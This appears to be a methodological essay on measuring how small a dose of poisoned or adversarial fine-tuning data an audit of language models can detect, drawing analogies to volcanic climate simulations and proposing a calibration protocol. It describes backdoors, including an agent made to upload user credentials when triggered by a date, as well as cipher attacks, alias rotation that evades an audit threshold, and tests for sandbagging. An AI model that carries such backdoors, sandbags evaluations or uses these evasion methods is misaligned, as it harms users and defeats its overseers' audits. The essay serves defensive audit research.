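A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has an advantage over an outside auditor because it holds the training data and the original model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested how much this access helps. They fine-tuned OpenAI models with eight kinds of attack and five harmless datasets. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

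The attacks were chosen to get past filters that check training examples one at a time. One teaches the model a cipher, so that it refuses a harmful request in plain English but answers the same request in the cipher. Others use a backdoor, insecure code, or a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that turns off refusals. One hides harmful examples in ordinary data, making up 1% of the total. Another trains the model on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model, which contain nothing visibly harmful.

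| Tools available to the agent | Detected with no false positives | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a safety test adapted to the attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including a summary of the data and a code interpreter | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

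Questions alone were nearly useless because the agent did not know what to ask. With the training data, it could work out the cipher, encode a harmful request and decode the answer. It could also find a backdoor's trigger phrase in the data. Access to the training data therefore lets an auditor run better tests of behaviour as well as inspect the data directly.

The agent can still easily miss small amounts of harmful data when it reads only a few examples. It found the attack with 1% harmful data only when other AI models had first read and summarised the whole dataset. The study tested no other share of harmful data, so it gives no detection limit for this attack. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested three shares of poisoned data while holding the number of exposures to poison roughly constant. Black-box detection stayed near zero at all three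 shares, while screening the data found some poisoned samples.

The headline detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false-positive rate is less precise than it looks. For each set of tools, the false-positive rate comes from 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single false alarm. Allowing no false alarms lowers the detection rate with all tools from 56.2% to 6.2%. The 100 audits also cover only five models, and repeated audits of the same models measure how consistent the agent is, not how often it would flag other harmless models. Even if none of the five were flagged, the true share of harmless models that would be flagged could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

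Repeated audits can still make the agent more reliable. Egler and colleagues had a second agent review ten separate audits of each model before giving its own score. When the audits used only questions and the training data, the review raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4% at a false-positive rate of zero.

Some of the false alarms may not have been mistakes. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests that the original would have refused, although its answers were not very coherent or useful. Ordinary instruction data can also weaken a model's safeguards, and the agent detected this more often when it had more capable tools. These detections are false positives for a company trying to catch attackers, but they may be correct for one deciding whether a model is safe to release. The same audit would then have two false-positive rates, and a detection limit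 calculated for one purpose would not apply to the other.

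## Where training data differs from a physical forcing, and how a study must adjust

A study of poisoned training data can copy the design of the eruption simulations, but not all of its assumptions. There are practical ways to adjust for most of the differences, and some are smaller than they look because volcanoes are messier than the comparison implies.

### A training example has no fixed effect

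A teragram of sulphur dioxide is the same quantity in every simulation, but the effect of a poisoned example depends on its content and format, the model and the training settings. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, and that the most damaging examples vary from model to model. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as coding tasks, or the reverse, without changing the content, misalignment rates fell significantly.

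An investigator also cannot judge the strength of a dataset by how explicitly harmful it looks. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) rated four harmful datasets by how explicit the harm was, then measured how often models trained on each gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code, the least explicit, had almost no effect. The rate of misaligned answers was 21.7% for bad medical advice, 13.9% for risky financial advice, and 6.4% for extreme sports advice, the most explicit.

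The remedy is to report the dose together with its actual effect, such as the attack success rate. Climate scientists have reason to do the same, because a teragram of sulphur dioxide has no fixed effect on the climate either. Schmidt and Black write in *Reckoning with the rocky relationship between eruption size and climate response* that an eruption's size is only loosely correlated with the severity of its climate effects. In *Radiative forcing by super-volcano eruptions*, Enger, Graversen and Theodorsen (2024) simulated eruptions of 26 to 3,000 teragrams and compared their results with earlier studies. They found that climate models agreed more closely on how the haze's opacity, the energy balance and the temperature relate to one another than on how any of these relates to the mass of sulphur dioxide. They expect the largest uncertainty to lie in the chemistry and physics of the gas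 after its release.

For poisoned data, the same separation can be written as a formula:

P(detection) = P(success) × P(detection | success) + P(failure) × P(detection | failure)

An attack counts as successful here if the poison produces the intended behaviour. With the target task known, *Localize-and-Detect* detected about 92% of successful attacks and 27% of weaker ones. These detection rates depend mostly on the audit, while the success rate depends on the training. If the same dose succeeded 80% of the time on another model, the expected detection rate would be 0.80 × 0.92 + 0.20 × 0.27, or about 79%.

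That prediction holds only if the audit's detection rates carry over to the new model, which a study can check. In *Localize-and-Detect* they carried over for successful attacks. The complete audit named the right task for 45 of 53 successful attacks with low-rank fine-tuning, and for 37 of 38 when the researchers trained all the weights. The evidence is less clear for weaker attacks. With the target task known, the audit detected 15 of 55 on Llama and 22 of 59 on Qwen, a difference that chance could explain. "Failure" also covers everything from no effect to one just below the 60% mark, so a study should record each attack's actual effect as a number.

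### Behaviour can appear abruptly

If eruptions of 5 and 7 teragrams cool the planet by known amounts, we have good physical reason to expect the cooling from a 6-teragram eruption to fall in between. A learned behaviour, however, may be absent at one dose of training data and fully present at the next.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained software agents, which run commands on a user's computer, to upload the user's credentials whenever the system date was in 2026. They varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 across 161 training runs, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of requests with the trigger. The backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and commonly installed with about 1,000 or more. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the seed. Four runs with the same mixture of data had success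 rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses differed by no more than 0.007.

The average success rate means little in this region. If the backdoor installs in half the runs, the average may describe none of the models, and the scatter is far larger than at a dose of zero, which breaks the assumption behind Currie's simple formula. The detection curve then largely follows the share of runs in which the backdoor installs. Four runs per dose are too few to estimate that share. If the true share is half, all four runs will have the same outcome one time in eight. The small differences between seeds in *Localize-and-Detect* would have been a poor guide to the variation under this attack.

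An investigator can deal with this in two passes. A first series with doses of 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 would have placed the SilentCall transition between 500 and 1,000. The investigator can then spend most of the training budget on doses in and just above that range.

Extrapolating beyond the tested doses is riskier still. The German backdoor that Clarke and colleagues studied disappeared when all 30,000 training examples were poisoned, both in Qwen and in a second model, Gemma 3 4B. But Gemma did learn the behaviour from 100,000 examples that were all poisoned, and in one run 74% of its answers were in German. Someone who had seen only the results from the smaller training sets would have concluded that training on poisoned data alone does not produce the backdoor.

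The clean data has to be realistic as well. In another of their experiments, 600 examples paired the name Michael with obsolete names for birds. A Qwen model trained on these alone adopted a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its responses to prompts containing the name. The rate rose to 71.9% when the team added 20,000 examples that paired other people's names with bird names still in use. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, so it is not limited to language models. A dose series that left out the clean data, or used an unrelated kind, could badly underestimate the poison's effect.

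The straight line in the Pinatubo study is also an empirical fit, which reduces climate scientists' advantage here. Wentland and colleagues used it because it matched their simulations, and they note that a polynomial or logarithmic curve would work equally well in their method. The line fails for large eruptions, but the size at which it fails differs between climate models. Cooling levelled off at about 40 teragrams of sulphur in the simulations of Raiter and colleagues, but between 50 and 150 in an earlier study they cite, which used a different model.

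But the bend has a physical explanation, the growth of larger particles, which shows in which direction an extrapolation will be wrong. Clarke and colleagues' regression model offers a similar explanation for their results, but it does not predict the dose at which a new behaviour will appear.

### A poisoner can choose what the audit misses

Unlike a volcano, an attacker who knows how an audit works can design the poisoned data to evade it. *Localize-and-Detect* presents an attack that rotated the planted content among five aliases. More than 60% of responses contained at least one alias, but no single alias reached the audit's 60% threshold, so the audit missed the attack.

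The researchers also tried to evade the audit with 12 attacks that expressed the planted content in alternative wordings, some of them surrounded by phrases common in the original model's responses. But all 12 were weaker than the attacks they replaced, and the audit caught the two that still succeeded. A dose series could measure how much strength an attack loses when it is made harder to detect.

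Even without a clever attacker, a detection limit measured on one family of interventions is weak evidence about the limit for another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately distorts its performance on an evaluation. With plain instructions, the test flagged 10 of 11 models that sandbagged in a targeted way but only 2 of 11 that did so uniformly. *PoisonForge*, which covers more than 200 attack configurations at a 1% dose, likewise warns that testing a single configuration risks underestimating a model's vulnerability.

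Which behaviours are easier to detect can change with the auditor's tools. When the agent in *AuditBench* could also read conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing program, its successes on deference to users rose from 17 to 41 of 64, while those on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

An average over a family of attack variants can hide a weakness that an attacker would exploit. If an audit catches 99% of models for nine variants and 10% for a tenth, its average is about 90%, but it will catch only 10% of the models from an attacker who knows about the tenth and uses it. A study should therefore report the detection rate for the worst variant beside the average, and some of the variants should come from people who know the audit and are trying to beat it. The resulting detection limit still applies only to attackers who do no better than those people did.

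*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer who controls the random numbers used in training can give certain classifiers backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes that some standard cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

An attacker who can only supply poisoned data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of its training examples. Training on those labels is a way of learning the rule, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could recover the rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it.

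In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, attack success and reconstruction rose together for a simple secret rule, and both stayed at chance for a cryptographically hard one. These results are reassuring about what is possible in principle, but they don't give an auditor a detection limit. The defender in the proof already has examples labelled as triggering or not triggering the backdoor, and Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

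### Repeating a test does not reveal a rare condition

Every simulated Pinatubo eruption puts haze in the stratosphere, so averaging more runs makes its effect clearer, but a backdoor may leave no trace in any answer to an ordinary prompt. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model agrees with a user's wrong answer only when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", and its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88% after the poisoning.

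Let q be the probability that the auditor's prompts include the trigger, p the probability that the backdoor responds each time, and n the number of repetitions. The probability of seeing the behaviour is

q × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Repeating the same prompts can raise the detection rate only as far as q, the probability that those prompts include the trigger. If q is 2%, even a million repetitions cannot raise the rate above 2%, and the auditor would need different prompts to exceed it.

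An auditor's chance of finding a backdoor depends on the kind of trigger. An auditor who gave a SilentCall agent the same task with 20 different years would very probably find the backdoor, since it fires on at least 99.6% of requests with the right date. But a trigger made of two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 100 million possible forms. A single detection limit for all backdoors would mix these two cases, so the study has to state how it chose the triggers. The auditor must not know more about them than a real auditor would.

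Another remedy is to measure something that does not require guessing the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, as its title indicates, looks for the trigger phrase in the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues check each command that an agent tries to run. Their monitor caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the uploads used the same command, however, so the test does not show how the monitor would handle a different one. Such a monitor can act only once the trigger occurs in use, so it is more a safeguard during deployment than an audit before release.

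Using too much poison can also make a backdoor easier to detect. When the poisoned examples in the SilentCall experiments did not outnumber the benign ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misfired on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When they did outnumber them, only 7 of 27 stayed within 2%, and misfiring rates often reached double digits. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger needs 29 independent requests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour if the misfiring rate is 10%, and 149 if it is 2%. For such an auditor, the detection limit may therefore depend on the balance between poisoned and benign examples, even though the number of poisoned examples determines whether the backdoor works.

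### Searching for an unknown pattern

Before analysing the runs, Wentland and colleagues used expert knowledge to set out the path from sulphur dioxide to reduced sunlight to lower temperature, so they knew which effects to look for. An auditor often has to search through many tasks, traits or internal features, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

*Localize-and-Detect* listed 141 tasks. If an audit tested that many with a 5% false-positive rate for each, and the tests were independent, a clean model would fail at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. Keeping the false-positive rate for the whole audit at 5% requires a rate of only 0.036% for each test. This raises the decision threshold from 1.645 to about 3.38 standard deviations and, in the invented example from the section on statistics, the detection limit from 66 poisoned examples to about 100.

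That is tolerable, but the calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution far into the tail, and a handful of clean models is too few to check this. In *Localize-and-Detect*, a 60% threshold that was safe for a shortlist of three tasks flagged most of the clean models when the audit searched all 141. A safer approach is to run the whole search on every clean model, record each model's highest score, and set the threshold from those maxima. This requires no assumption about independence or the shape of the distribution. It also works for an AI agent that chooses what to investigate, because the whole investigation counts as one test.

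The auditor can also split the prompts, using one half to find the most suspicious pattern and the other half to test it. A pattern that stood out by chance in the first half will usually disappear in the second.

A rule for detecting training-data exposure can be too strict. Opoku and Banahene set a rule in advance for declaring that a model had seen a test's questions, which required two separate confidence intervals to exclude zero. They then planted an advantage of ten percentage points in their own data. With 200 questions, the rule detected it in 5% of audits based on a mathematics test and 11% of those based on a science test. One of the two intervals alone would have detected it in 96% and 100%. The strict rule raised false alarms at most 0.4% of the time, but a null result from it would have been very weak evidence that the model had not seen the questions. After measuring this,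 they registered a larger audit.

### One Earth, and a few very large models

The clearest advantage an audit study has over a climate study is that researchers can copy a model exactly and retrain a small one many times, while they have only one Earth. The SilentCall team did 161 runs, and *Localize-and-Detect* used more than 200 poisoned models. No one could run that many experiments on the real climate. The advantage shrinks with scale because developers rarely repeat their largest training runs, so the detection limit for those models has to be estimated from smaller ones.

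The evidence on whether limits carry over from one model to another is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor hardly changes with model size, which is encouraging for the attack side. On the audit side, *Localize-and-Detect* repeated 12 of its attacks on other models. The complete audit named the right task for 8 of the 12 on Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, and also on the 8-billion-weight Llama, but for only 4 on a 3-billion-weight Llama. On that smaller Llama, the second stage still detected 10 of the 12 when the researchers supplied the task, but the first stage shortlisted the right task only for the four models with a verse attack. A study done on the smaller Llama would therefore have underestimated the audit's performance on the larger one.

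*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors. In that programme, methods that look for statistical anomalies in the weights worked best on small models and became much less effective on large, complex ones. A detection limit measured on small models with such a method would be far too optimistic for large ones.

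Some behaviours also take a lot of computing to study. Souly and colleagues point out that a model fresh from its initial training completes harmful requests because it has not yet been taught to refuse. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers therefore becomes visible only after safety training, so testing it requires every training stage. For their experiments on initial training, they instead used a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. This substitute saves a lot of computing, but using it assumes that harmful behaviour responds to the dose in the same way as the language switch.

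The best available remedy is to measure the limit at three or more model sizes, see whether it changes with size, and then check the predicted limit on a few large models. Fine-tuning costs much less than initial training, so for poisoned fine-tuning data this check may be affordable even at full size. A small check can refute a limit more easily than confirm it. If the audit catches all five large models tested at the predicted limit, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. But if it misses two of the five, the claimed rate of 95% is probably wrong, because if that rate were true, a result that bad would occur only about 2% of the time.

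### A protocol for measuring a detection limit

No published standard appears to exist for calibrating language-model audits with graded doses. TrojAI is the nearest large precedent. Its evaluators, including a team at NIST, built collections of clean and backdoored models, and research groups submitted detection software that ran without them on models they could not see. The programme also studied how easily backdoors can be detected when they work only some of the time, but the summary of its findings compares methods and kinds of model and does not give a smallest detectable dose.

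The steps below combine these precedents with the remedies above. The running example is a hypothetical study in which a company wants to find the detection limit of an audit for fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights.

1. **Name the family of interventions.** In the invented study, an attacker adds training examples that plant a fixed word or sentence in one task. The investigator lists the tasks, the kinds of planted content and the training method, then draws a different attack at random for each model. The results will describe this family and no other.

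2. **Choose the dose scale.** Here it is the number of poisoned examples in a training set of 20,000. The investigator also records the poisoned share, the kind of clean data, the learning rate and the length of training. A pilot with two models at each of several doubling doses shows roughly where detection begins. Because the size of the training set is fixed, the number and share of poisoned examples rise together, so the investigator repeats one dose with more clean data to find out which of them matters.

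3. **Train benign controls.** The company fine-tunes 120 clean models with the same recipe and varied harmless data. Some of them receive clean examples of the tasks that the attacks target. The investigator runs the complete audit on 60 of these models and sets the threshold at the third-highest score, which gives an expected false-positive rate of 3/61, or 4.9%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* took its threshold from 171 genuine models in a similar way, accepting a 10% false-positive rate. Even with that many, the true rate could plausibly lie between 6% and 15%. Setting the threshold from clean models can also reveal unused sensitivity. In *Localize-and-Detect*, with the target task known, 77 of the 108 poisoned models scored above every clean result, but only 64 reached the fixed threshold of 60%.

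4. **Include a dose of zero.** The other 60 clean models go into the audit alongside the poisoned ones and provide an independent measure of the false-positive rate. If the audit flags one, the investigator should find out why. Reese and colleagues report that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Flagging one of these is a false alarm in a search for attackers, but it may still be a real weakness.

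5. **Repeat over seeds.** The company trains ten models, each with its own seed, at 15, 30, 45, 60, 80 and 120 poisoned examples. If the models at some dose divide into those with a strong effect and those with none, it trains more at that dose.

6. **Audit blind, with a fixed budget.** Someone other than the auditor trains the models and shuffles their order. Each model gets the same number of queries and the same working time. In *AuditBench*, for instance, the agent had to stop investigating after writing 25,000 tokens. TrojAI's evaluators kept their test models on their own machines because research groups that took them home could have solved the cases by hand. If people take part in the real audit, they should take part in the study too, under the same limits.

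7. **Fit the curve.** The investigator fits the detection probability against the dose, checks for a ceiling, and fits it again against the realised effect. If the true curve is the one from the section on statistics, this design should estimate a limit of about 66 examples with a standard error of 8. The upper 95% confidence bound is then about 79, well inside the tested range.

8. **Test a held-out family.** The final models carry an attack that played no part in designing the audit or setting its threshold. Suppose the company trains 20 models in which the planted content rotates among several aliases, each with 120 poisoned examples, and the audit flags only four. The limit from step 7 clearly does not extend to this attack. Poor transfer is a realistic outcome, since TrojAI's detection methods often failed when researchers moved them from images to language.

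The hypothetical study needs 200 models besides the pilot, fewer than *Localize-and-Detect* trained. That is still very expensive for testing a single audit method, but the same models can be used to test other methods later, as long as the people designing those methods have not seen the models.

### Reporting the limit

The way an audit reports its results can undo much of this work. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of software that forensic laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. The relevant standard emphasises that audits establish the software's limitations but does not require laboratories to specify the limitations they find. Several audit reports described false positives as correct behaviour or as "not unexpected", and none called a failure unacceptable. A laboratory could therefore comply with the standard without telling a court under what conditions the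 software is unreliable.

A detection limit should be harder to misread if the conditions stand in the same sentence as the number. For the invented study, supposing that the audit flagged 3 of the 60 clean models in step 4, the sentence could be:

> This audit sends 20,000 queries to a fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model and its original version, without access to weights or training data. With 95% confidence, it flags at least 95% of models whose 20,000 training examples include 80 to 120 that plant a fixed word or sentence in one of the listed tasks. At 80 such examples, the planted text appears in a median of 70% of responses to that task. The audit also flags about 5% of clean fine-tuned models (3 of 60, upper 95% bound 12%). It caught only 4 of 20 models in which the planted text varied, and we have not tested it on backdoors with a trigger phrase.
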